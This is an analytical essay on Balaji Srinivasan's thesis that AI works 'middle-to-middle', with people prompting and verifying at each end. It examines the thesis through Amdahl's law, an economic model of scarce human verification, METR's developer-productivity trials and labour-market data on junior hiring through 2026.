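# Balaji Srinivasan's thesis that AI works "middle-to-middle", not "end-to-end"

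## What Srinivasan claimed and how he qualified it

In June 2025, the investor and writer Balaji Srinivasan described artificial intelligence as working "middle-to-middle". He meant that a person has to tell an AI system what to do and check what it produces, while the system does the work in between. He contrasted this with "end-to-end" work, in which one worker or machine handles a task from deciding what to do to confirming that the result is right. He made the argument in a short post on X, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the same month in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025), and he drew conclusions from it about business spending, jobs and what kind of intelligence AI is.

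Srinivasan is a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a former general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He wrote *The Network State* (2022), a book about online communities that buy land and seek recognition as countries. He invests in crypto and expects nearly everything of value to end up on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. In *All Property Becomes Cryptography*, he put the share at "99%+". This bears on the thesis because he also proposes cryptography as a remedy for AI output that nobody can check. In the June post, he argued that AI can break captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but can't fake a balance on a blockchain. In *Balaji Srinivasan*, an a16z podcast episode from April 2026, he again proposed cryptographic proof as a way to rebuild trust online. Because he invests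 in crypto, he has some reason to see the problem as widespread, but his argument about instructing and checking AI doesn't depend on crypto.

### From the post to the essay

The thesis was the first item in a list of eight "miscellaneous thoughts". Srinivasan wrote that AI does only the middle of a task, so prompting and verifying become "the new bottleneck" and business spending shifts towards the two edges even as the middle gets faster. His next item was that AI "really means amplified intelligence, not agentic intelligence", meaning that a smarter user gets a smarter AI. He had used the term "amplified intelligence" since at least a December 2023 debate with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. The other items covered topics including jobs (AI lets people do any job, if only passably),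 military drones and open-source models.

He explained himself at more length in The Network State Podcast's *Benedict Evans on decades of disruption*, a conversation with the technology analyst Benedict Evans released on 7 July 2025. He said that prompting is like programming at a higher level, and that verifying requires the user to know the field. If an AI prints a page of symbols from an unfamiliar area of mathematics, for example, it takes someone like the mathematician Terence Tao to tell whether they are real or gibberish. He also worded his claims more carefully than in the post, saying that prompting and verifying were now the bottlenecks "in many areas" and calling AI in its "current incarnation" amplified intelligence.

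The fullest written version is an essay on his own website. Srinivasan, in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, repeated all eight points of the June list and added two, one on why images are easier to check than text and one on how much AI to use. The essay carries no date, but he linked in it to a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), a podcast episode from 28 July, so it probably appeared on that day or later. (He could have added the link afterwards, in which case the essay might be older.)

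Some of the changes made the thesis stronger. In June Srinivasan said that spending "migrates towards the edges", but in the essay he said that AI moves "all costs" there. He gave no figures for either version. "All" is hard to take literally, because he also wrote in the essay that every call to a model is expensive, and that expense falls in the middle.

Other changes supplied reasons that the post had lacked. Current agents, he wrote, "can't set complex goals, or properly verify outputs", so the user has to put a lot of effort into prompting, verifying and "system integrating". He didn't explain the last item, but it presumably means connecting the AI's output to the other software a business runs, which is work that doesn't clearly belong to either end. He also pointed to a physical limit. An AI system doesn't gather its own information about its situation, so people have to "sense context"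 and type it in. Prompting therefore involves gathering information as well as finding the right words. He also proposed that the best amount of AI in any piece of work is somewhere between using none, which is slow, and using it for everything, which is "slop".

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small physiotherapy clinic wants a web page where patients can book appointments. The task begins before anyone opens an AI tool. Her receptionist spends the mornings on the phone, callers give up, and the owner concludes that online booking would help. In Srinivasan's thesis, prompting includes that choice of goal. It also includes supplying the facts about the clinic that the system can't get on its own: a first visit takes an hour and later ones half that, one therapist is away on Thursdays, and many of the patients are over seventy and will use a phone. She works on the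 wording only after that. Srinivasan told Evans that good engineering managers prompt well because they name the components they want, such as React or Tailwind, two common toolkits for building web pages, rather than just asking for code.

The AI then writes the text, lays out the page and codes the program that stores the bookings. A plain chatbot would leave the owner to install the code. An agent (an AI system that takes many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor) might also open the page, fill in the form as a patient would, read the error message and fix the fault. An agent therefore does more of the middle, and may do some checking too. On Srinivasan's account of the tools of 2025, it still doesn't reach the ends, because the owner chose the goal and has to decide whether the page is good enough for patients.

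That decision is verification, which means establishing that the output is correct and fit for use. Some of this takes seconds, such as spotting a misplaced button or the wrong photograph. Srinivasan observed on The Network State Podcast that the eye can check images and interfaces almost at once, while somebody has to read database code slowly and carefully. Looking at the screen doesn't reveal whether two patients can book the same half-hour or whether a stranger can download the list of names. Evans doubted that the difference in difficulty is between pictures and text. He had asked an image generator for a 1960s French sports car. Anyone would notice a second steering wheel, he said, but only an automotive expert would see if the car were so badly balanced that it would roll over on a bend. Evans seems to have the stronger argument, because checking is quick when the fault is easy to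 see, and pictures can also contain faults that most people would miss.

Amplified intelligence is AI whose results depend on the user's skill. A web developer using the clinic's tool would ask for protection against double bookings at the outset and test for it at the end, while the clinic's owner might think of neither. Agentic intelligence, as Srinivasan uses the term, is AI that sets complex goals and checks its own work independently of a user. Such a system would notice the clinic's abandoned calls, decide that a booking page was the answer, build it, and check the next month's appointments to see whether it had worked. This definition is much stricter than the software industry's usual one, which covers more or less anything that takes several steps with tools, so two people can agree on what a product does and still disagree about whether it is agentic.

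Evans had a real example of the same kind. OpenAI had advertised Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, with a sample project about smartphone adoption in various countries. Evans, who had spent years as a mobile industry analyst, found several problems with it. The prompt didn't define "adoption", which could mean phones sold, phones in use or something else. One of the two sources measured web traffic, which overstates expensive phones because their owners use them more. The output also reversed the percentages from the other source. Evans said he had to be a mobile analyst to know any of this. He concluded that the tool is excellent for gathering material on a subject the user already knows well, and poor for one the user doesn't. This is a single example from one product, picked out by a sceptic, although OpenAI had chosen it as a showcase.

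### Constrained AI and many rival models

Srinivasan placed the thesis inside a larger picture he calls "constrained AI", as opposed to omnipotent AI. He listed four kinds of constraint: AI is expensive to run and its makers compete; it can't solve certain chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations; people have to prompt and verify it; and people have to collect its context. He also argued that AI is "polytheistic", meaning that there are many strong models with similar abilities, and power balances out among rival combinations of people and machines. These ideas support each other less than their arrangement in one essay suggests. Several rival models could each do whole tasks without people, and a single dominant model could still need a person at both ends. High prices don't give a person anything to do at the start or end of a task, and neither do hard equations, which people can't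 solve either. (He also wrote that AI "provably" can't solve the cryptographic ones, which goes too far because the security of cryptography rests on assumptions that certain problems are hard.) The middle-to-middle claim therefore depends on the need for people to prompt, verify and supply context. He supported this with observations about current tools but didn't argue that the need is permanent.

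### What he said could change

Srinivasan ended the June post by writing that "self-prompting, self-verifying, and self-replicating AI in the physical world" could change his list if it "really gets going", though "open research questions" remained before that point. Marginal Revolution reprinted this qualification with the rest of the post.

The condition is awkward to apply because it combines things that could happen separately. An AI that wrote its own instructions and checked its own results inside a software company would replace people at both ends of that company's programming work. It would still not meet the condition as he worded it, because it would have no body and would not copy itself. Self-replication has more to do with his hopes for a balance of power than with the effort of checking a web page. A fair test of the claim about the two ends of a task should require only self-prompting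 and self-verifying.

In the essay, Srinivasan described the limits on agents as current ones, writing of "today's AI", "the current crop of agents" and what AI "currently requires" from people. He allowed that these limits might fall, for instance if someone united the probabilistic "System 1" thinking of AI models with the logical "System 2" thinking that computers have long been good at. The labels come from psychology, where System 1 is quick intuition and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. He called uniting the two an open research problem too.

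Srinivasan had told Evans that such a union was already beginning, with models detecting that a question needs exact calculation and running a short program to get the answer. He said this was "getting better" but "surprisingly not amazing" two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He had also described how the physical limit could lift. Robots and self-driving cars would gather knowledge of the world directly, until an AI knew the height of Everest because a robot had hiked up it. He was thus treating the limits as features of a stage in the technology.

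### Three readings of the thesis

"Middle-to-middle" can stand for three different claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

Read as a description, the thesis is that AI tools in mid-2025 did not choose complex goals for themselves and did not check their own work well enough for a user to rely on it. Srinivasan plainly asserted this. Better agents in 2026 could make this description outdated, but they couldn't show that it was wrong when he wrote it.

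The economic version of the thesis is that as AI makes the middle of a task cheap, cost and time accumulate in prompting and verifying. Srinivasan asserted this too, more strongly in the essay than in the post, and he was still pressing the point about checking in April 2026, in a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026). The economic claim does not follow from the description, because a person can be indispensable at the end of a task and spend almost no time or money there, as when one look at a picture is enough to check it. The economic claim could also hold after the description stopped being accurate. Agents might take over most of the checking on a project, and the part left for people could still be the most expensive item in the budget.

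The most ambitious reading is that people will stay at both ends however capable AI becomes. Srinivasan did not assert this in the post or the essay, and his qualifications show that he did not hold this view, but some readers understood him that way. One, who mentioned more than thirty years of work in AI, replied under the essay that most of its conclusions assumed a fairly static technology. The criticism is unfair given the closing paragraphs, but it is understandable as a response to the headings, because "AI doesn't take your job" and the rule that the best amount of AI is less than 100% are both stated without a time limit. Repeating those lines without the ending presents an observation about 2025 as a permanent rule about AI. Srinivasan also never said how long he expected the open research problems to stay open, so any forecast he made has no deadline.

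## Why cost and time move to prompting and verifying

The claim that time and money collect at the two ends of a task rests partly on arithmetic that computer engineers have used since the 1960s. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − m) + m/s)

Here m is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old, with 1 − m for the unchanged parts and m/s for the faster one. However large s becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − m), because the unchanged parts still take as long as they did.

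### A ten-hour task

Suppose a developer spends one hour specifying a job, seven hours doing it and two hours checking it, for a total of ten hours. An AI system does the middle part 20 times faster, so m is 0.7 and s is 20. The seven hours become 21 minutes, and the whole job takes 3.35 hours, which is about three times faster. Specifying and checking still take three hours, but their share of the total time rises from 30% to about 90%.

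| Hours | Without AI | With AI | With AI, unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doing | 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Checking | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3.35 | 5.35 |
| Speedup | – | 3.0 | 1.9 |

If the AI did the middle instantly, three hours of work would remain, and the whole job would be 3.33 times faster. Making the middle instant rather than 20 times faster would save 21 minutes, while cutting the checking time by a quarter would save 30. This is a good reason for a business to focus on prompting and verifying. Starting other jobs while the AI works doesn't remove the limit, because every job still needs three hours of the developer's attention.

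The last column covers work that the developer doesn't know well. Someone who has written a program herself knows why each part is there, but someone checking an AI's version may have to work that out from scratch. If this takes four hours, the speedup falls to about 1.9, and if it took 8.65 hours, the AI would save her no time.

These hours are invented, and the calculation assumes that AI doesn't change the time spent specifying and checking. If AI halved that time too, the job would take 1.85 hours and the speedup would be 5.4. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends on how much AI helps with specifying and checking, which Amdahl's law doesn't determine.

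### A larger share or a higher cost

In the June 2025 post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Srinivasan wrote that spending "migrates" to prompting and verifying. If he meant their share of spending, the second column of the table is enough to make him right, because the time spent on the ends does not increase while the total falls by two thirds.

According to a16z, Srinivasan made a stronger claim in an April 2026 podcast episode, arguing that AI makes things cheaper to create but more expensive to verify. That requires something like the case in the third column, where checking takes more hours than it used to. Amdahl's law doesn't imply this increase, so the claim needs a separate argument.

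At least two things besides unfamiliarity could explain the extra checking. One is that there is more work to check. A developer who now finishes three jobs in the time of one has six hours of checking instead of two, even though each job takes as long to check as before. The other is that AI removes some of the signs people used to rely on. A carefully written report once suggested that somebody had spent time on it, and a reader who can no longer assume this has to look at the contents more closely. This second reason seems closer to Srinivasan's concerns, given his interest in cryptographic proof as a remedy for fakes.

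Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, described the trend differently in a16z crypto's interview *AI just gave you superpowers*. He said the cost of verification is also falling, but more slowly than the cost of automation. If so, the verification gap (the difference between how fast AI produces output and how fast people can check it) can widen even as each check gets cheaper. Lazzarin's version is easier to defend for a single piece of work, since AI can also help the person checking it by explaining code or looking up a reference. Srinivasan could still be right about the total cost of verification if output grows faster than the cost of each check falls.

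### Why code takes longer to check than pictures

Checking time also depends on the medium. In his essay, Srinivasan summed up the contrast he had drawn with Evans between pictures and code by calling AI "better for visuals than verbals". He linked to an exchange on X with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work. Karpathy explained the difference more fully in his reply, which the Vukutu blog post *Doing and thinking* reproduced.

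Karpathy divided creative work into generation and discrimination. He borrowed the terms from generative adversarial networks, a type of AI in which one network produces images and another judges them. A painter generates by making a brush stroke, then discriminates by looking at the painting for a while to see whether the stroke improved it.

He wrote that images are by far the easiest to judge because the brain processes them so quickly. People who build image generators can compare huge grids of results. Text is much harder. Readers can skim it, but it is precise, so they also have to reason about what it means, especially if it is code. Audio may be harder still because nobody can skim it. A hundred pictures fit on one screen, but listening to a hundred three-minute songs takes five hours.

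According to Karpathy, language models had made generating code almost instant but had done very little to help with discrimination, the work of judging whether the code is good. He complained mainly that they produced far too much code per request. He wanted them to break a problem into small steps that a person could check one at a time, which would make verification easier by changing how the AI does the middle of the work.

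He also cited Amdahl's law, and his account of programming suggests that the ten-hour example overstates the speedup. He wrote that programmers spend most of their time staring at code and thinking through unusual cases, and that generation and discrimination alternate throughout the work. Some of the seven hours of "doing" would then already be checking. If four of them were, and AI sped up only the other three, the job would take 7.15 hours, a speedup of 1.4. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for later agents, which can run a program and fix some of its faults, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as the middle.

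### A model with scarce human checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is the most developed economic treatment of the problem. It models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and the human capacity to verify is the scarce input. The paper uses "verification" to mean steering AI systems as well as checking them, so the term includes some of what Srinivasan calls prompting.

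Every task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate task i is

c_A(i) = i / K_C

where i ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and K_C is the stock of computing power. The cost to verify it is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

where w is the wage, t_fb is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S_nm is the accumulated experience of the people checking. That time runs from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as costly, even if the active checking is short, because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until then.

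Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage. They can afford to verify it when the cost of verification, c_H, is below the verification budget, B, which is the most anyone will pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm may gain by using the output unchecked.

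Their central result follows from how they set up these costs. The share of tasks that machines can do cheaply rises with computing power until it reaches 100%. The share that people can afford to verify depends on experience, wages, waiting times and budgets, not on computing power. If machines could do 90% of tasks cheaply and people could afford to verify 40%, then machines could cheaply do at least half of all tasks without people being able to afford to verify them. More computing power would increase that share.

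This result is about a ceiling and doesn't require the cost of verification to rise. In the model, that cost rises when people lose experience, which Catalini and colleagues expect to happen as AI takes over the junior work that trains future experts. It can also rise when experts' pay increases faster than their skill. A checker with four times the experience and five times the wage costs 25% more per task, even though she works faster.

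One of the model's several weak points is its definition of verification. Once a check becomes measurable, for instance because a programmer has turned it into an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead. Human verification therefore stays scarce partly because the definition excludes whatever machines learn to check. The theory is compatible with the work left for people being most of the economy or only a small part of it.

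AI that checks other AI poses a more serious problem. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues set the cost to verify at the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls as computing power grows. On its own, this would eventually make every task cheap to verify, and the bottleneck would disappear. They avoid that conclusion by adding a large penalty for errors that the two systems share. In *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray reported the reasoning that systems with the same assumptions can reinforce the same errors and create false confidence. That is plausible, but the large penalty is an assumption, and its real size is an empirical question. It might be much smaller when the checker is a different kind of system from the one that did the work.

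Catalini and colleagues also only sketched their extensions, leaving the full mathematics to a later version. Like Srinivasan, Catalini has worked in crypto (he co-founded the payments company Lightspark) and recommends cryptographic records as part of the solution. The paper warns about AI checking AI, but Catalini made a milder argument in the a16z crypto interview. He said AI will verify AI in many cases, with a series of such checks before the work reaches the last human.

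### What METR measured

Amdahl's law and this model are of little use for estimating how long people actually spend prompting and verifying. The best-known experiment on AI and developers' time dates from early 2025, so the tools it tested are now well out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real jobs on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 jobs they completed, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each job took.

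The jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues warned against applying this result to all software work, since these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings to measure how developers spent their time. Developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and some of it prompting. In the 44 usable recordings of jobs that allowed AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. Testing and debugging had a separate label, so the 9% understates the time spent checking, but it is far below the 90% in the ten-hour example.

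The trial therefore gives only limited support to the economic claim. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and writing the code himself. Checking took time, but the middle had not become fast enough for prompting and verifying to dominate. The developers' familiarity with the code should make checking quicker, but it also makes doing the job by hand quicker, and Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

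*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, weakened the headline figure. It estimated an 18.8% slowdown, but its method, which is better suited to a small number of developers, gave a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower. It also calculated that AI could have helped on between 2.6% and 82.1% of the jobs. AI could therefore have sped up most of the jobs even if it slowed developers down on average.

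METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, but the uncertainty range for each group included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considered these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the largest gains. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

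In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. This may be because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a data dashboard that would have taken days and doesn't matter much. The 2025 trial gives a reason to distrust these self-reports, but they are consistent with the middle having become much faster since then. They don't measure how much of the remaining time goes to prompting and checking.

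### When a check is worth paying for

So far the argument has assumed that somebody has to check the work. Often nobody does, and this can be a sensible choice. Checking pays only if

probability of an error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a mistake would cost a business $2,000 and a $60 check catches every mistake. Checking saves money only if the AI gets more than 3% of jobs wrong. At an error rate of 5%, it prevents an average loss of $100 per job. At 1%, it prevents an average loss of only $20, so the business does better by skipping it.

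More reliable AI can therefore reduce the time people spend checking its work, even if it can't verify anything itself. If the developer in the ten-hour example could safely skip her two-hour check, the job would take 1.35 hours, and the speedup would be 7.4 instead of the supposed maximum of 3.33. Amdahl's law would still hold, but the check would no longer be a fixed part of the job. This is the most important limit on the economic claim because it requires only that AI make fewer mistakes.

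Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the possible loss and on how many mistakes the check catches. With a possible loss of $200,000, the same $60 check pays for itself at any error rate above 0.03%. With a possible loss of $2,000 and a 5% error rate, a check that caught only half of the mistakes would prevent an average loss of $50 and would no longer be worth $60. Long, unfamiliar code may go unchecked for this reason, even when it contains many errors.

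The business also has to know its error rate, which requires checking some of the work. A sample may be enough. Checking one job in ten costs an average of $6 per job, but the business has to keep sampling if the AI or the work keeps changing.

Finally, the business may not bear the whole loss. Suppose a mistake costs the business $2,000 and its customers another $8,000. At a 1% error rate, the check would prevent an average loss of $100, but only $20 of that would fall on the business, so it would still skip the check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check too little for this reason, and they propose liability rules and mandatory insurance to make firms account for their customers' losses too.

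## What the thesis implies for jobs and skill

If a person has to start every task and check the result, people's jobs may seem safe. Srinivasan encouraged that conclusion with three slogans in 2025 and another in 2026.

Srinivasan's best-known claim about jobs is that AI "doesn't take your job, it lets you do any job". He reasoned that AI gives people basic competence in fields they never trained in. A user can become "a passable UX designer", planning how people move through an app or website, or a decent special-effects animator. He added that passable work isn't good work and often needs a specialist to polish it.

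He also wrote that AI "takes the job of the previous AI". He argued that once a business has a place in its workflow for AI-generated images or code, it moves its spending on that task to the latest model. Midjourney replaced Stable Diffusion in this way, and GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.

Srinivasan describes AI as amplified intelligence, meaning that a user who knows more will prompt and verify better. His slogan for this is "the smarter you are, the smarter the AI is". In the post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he added that better writers are better prompters.

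By April 2026, Srinivasan had discussed on a16z's podcast why AI makes everyone a CEO rather than making CEOs obsolete, according to a16z. The comparison fits his thesis because CEOs spend much of their time deciding what other people should do and judging what they produce.

The two slogans about taking jobs are less reassuring than they sound. If AI lets anyone do any job passably, other people can use it to do yours. A clinic owner who gets a usable booking page from an AI has gained an ability, but a web developer has lost a customer or kept only a day's polishing work. The slogan about the previous AI applies only to work that a business has already given to AI, and a business that now uses Stable Diffusion for its pictures may once have hired an illustrator.

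### How many people the two ends require

Suppose a translation agency employs ten people. Each spends 30% of the week finding out what clients want and checking finished translations, and the other 70% translating. AI takes over all the translating. Every translation still needs a person at both ends, as Srinivasan described, but the remaining work fills only three full-time jobs. If clients order as much as before, the agency needs seven fewer people.

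To keep all ten busy, it would have to sell about 3.3 times as many translations, which is also the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. If orders only doubled, it would have work for six.

The outcome depends mostly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose that wages are the agency's only cost, the AI is free, and competition forces the agency to pass the whole saving on to clients. The price of a translation then falls by 70%, and the number of people it needs is

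people = 10 × 0.3^(1 − e)

where e is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0, clients buy the same amount whatever the price. At 1, they spend the same total amount, so they buy 3.3 times as much when the price falls by 70%.

| Elasticity of demand | Translations sold, compared with before | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 10 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 times | 18 |

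These assumptions favor the workers. If wages were only half of the price, the same saving would lower the price by 35%, and with an elasticity of 1 there would be work for fewer than five people. Keeping all ten employed would require an elasticity of about 2.8. If the agency kept the saving as profit, clients would have no reason to order more, and three people could do all the work.

If AI makes verification harder, as Srinivasan claims, the extra work would protect jobs but limit productivity gains. For example, if the two ends took twice as long when AI did the middle, the agency would need six people to meet the same demand. Output can also grow because people find new uses for work that AI makes easier, as some respondents to METR's 2026 survey may have done.

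The need for people at both ends means that some jobs will remain, but it doesn't determine how many. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on the elasticity of demand for what its workers produce.

### Who gains most from AI

Several large studies found that AI helps beginners more than skilled people, the opposite of what we would expect if AI amplifies the user's intelligence. In research published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents, some of whom worked with an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

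Programming shows a similar pattern. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Productivity rose by 26% on average, but junior developers made most of the gains, and senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. Consistent with this, AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's early-2025 trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, concluded that gains go mainly to inexperienced developers and new projects.

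*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), another review of AI coding assistants, gives Srinivasan a little support. Of the six papers it covers that discussed developers' experience, five suggested that juniors benefit more, and one found benefits only for experienced developers. Practice with the AI tools themselves had neutral or positive effects. Knowing how to use the tool may therefore matter more than years of programming, which would fit the remark about good prompters better than the one about smart users.

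Most of these results come from tools that suggest replies or code. There is less research on agents, and *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (January 2026) noted that there was little evidence on how developers with different levels of experience work with them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment with 59 computer science students at two US colleges, some using a coding agent and others a chatbot. The agent raised productivity and made the students' previous skill matter less to the result, which again counts against Srinivasan. But the students who used it understood their code less well, which made the code harder to extend in a second task.

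*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), which followed developers in industry over two "focus days", also found that inexperience with agents was a major factor in the results. Between the two days, the developers' work with agents came closer in code quality and readability to solutions written without AI, though the gap in functionality mostly remained.

The slogan and the studies can both be right, because the users who gain most from AI need not be the ones who get the best results. Suppose a novice resolves 10 enquiries a day and an expert 20. If AI adds 34% to the novice's output and nothing to the expert's, the novice resolves 13.4, which is still fewer than the expert's 20. Srinivasan is right if he means only that a skilled user ends up with better work. If he means that AI multiplies the skill people already have, the customer-service results contradict him, because the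 gap between novices and experts should then have widened.

The kind of task probably matters too. In customer support, a suggested reply gives a beginner what an experienced colleague already knows, and the customer's response soon shows whether it helped. Someone designing a database has to know what to ask for, and may not discover a fault for months. Skill should matter more in database design, although most of the programming trials haven't found that it does.

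Those trials may overstate how well beginners do, however, since a count of finished tasks can miss bad work. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites research in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code while feeling more confident. That research used early tools, but it illustrates the problem with testing Srinivasan's claim on speed alone, because the advantage he attributes to skilled users is partly that they notice mistakes.

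### The employment record up to late 2026

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Srinivasan's slogan could therefore be true for everyone who already has a job and still falsely reassure people looking for one.

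The 1.5 million figure can't establish that AI is the cause. It measures the distance from a trend line, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Another of their findings is more closely connected to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly moved in the wider economy. The researchers also write in the report's subtitle that AI is "opening new routes between jobs", which is close to what Srinivasan hoped for.

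Call centres are a useful test of that hope, because customer service is the field where novices gained so much from AI. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs estimated that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, headcount falls year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not falling in any of the previous 62. For most call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs, AI has not yet opened up "any job". Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

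The evidence on what caused the decline is again mostly about timing. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in line with other office work before ChatGPT but fell behind afterwards, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely explanation. Other changes within the industry could still be the cause. The decline also isn't universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes continued growth in Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That figure covers far more than call centres, and outsourcing there could grow even while the worldwide total fell if companies moved work to cheaper countries.

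*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has the most detailed data. Its August 2026 version uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy.

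They also found that the decline came mainly from less hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use AI to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising. This supports part of Srinivasan's optimism, since employment seems to fare better where AI amplifies workers than where it replaces them. It also suggests that both are happening.

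Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which over-represents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *The AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), they added that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms, which supports AI as a cause.

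A study described in University of Warwick's *Remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* attributes most of the slowdown in early-career hiring to remote work, though one of its authors allowed that AI may still matter. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap persisted after they controlled for remote work. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment. It did find that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with the largest losses among low earners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found the opposite pattern, in which employment adjusted and base pay changed little. The two studies use different data and age groups, so they may both be right, but neither supports the idea that workers who keep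 their jobs lose nothing.

### Who will learn to check

A fall in junior hiring, whatever its cause, is a particular problem for the middle-to-middle thesis, because the thesis depends on people who can recognise bad output. Most of them learned to do so through years of the kind of work AI now does.

Catalini made this objection in his interview with a16z crypto. He described an "AI sandwich" in which a director or small team sets the course, a swarm of agents does the work, and top experts check it. The arrangement is nearly the same as Srinivasan's, but Catalini was explicit that it might employ few people. He expects companies to let go of average and younger workers first, since one senior person with AI can do the work of many. Each company saves money, but together they stop training the people who would later do the checking. Catalini and colleagues call the possible result a "hollow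 economy".

Experts aren't secure either. Catalini described a "codifier's curse", in which every decision an expert makes while checking AI output becomes data that can train a system to make it without her. She has to keep moving to harder problems. Companies that need new experts also have a reason to let others train them, because a junior can leave for a competitor after three years of learning the work.

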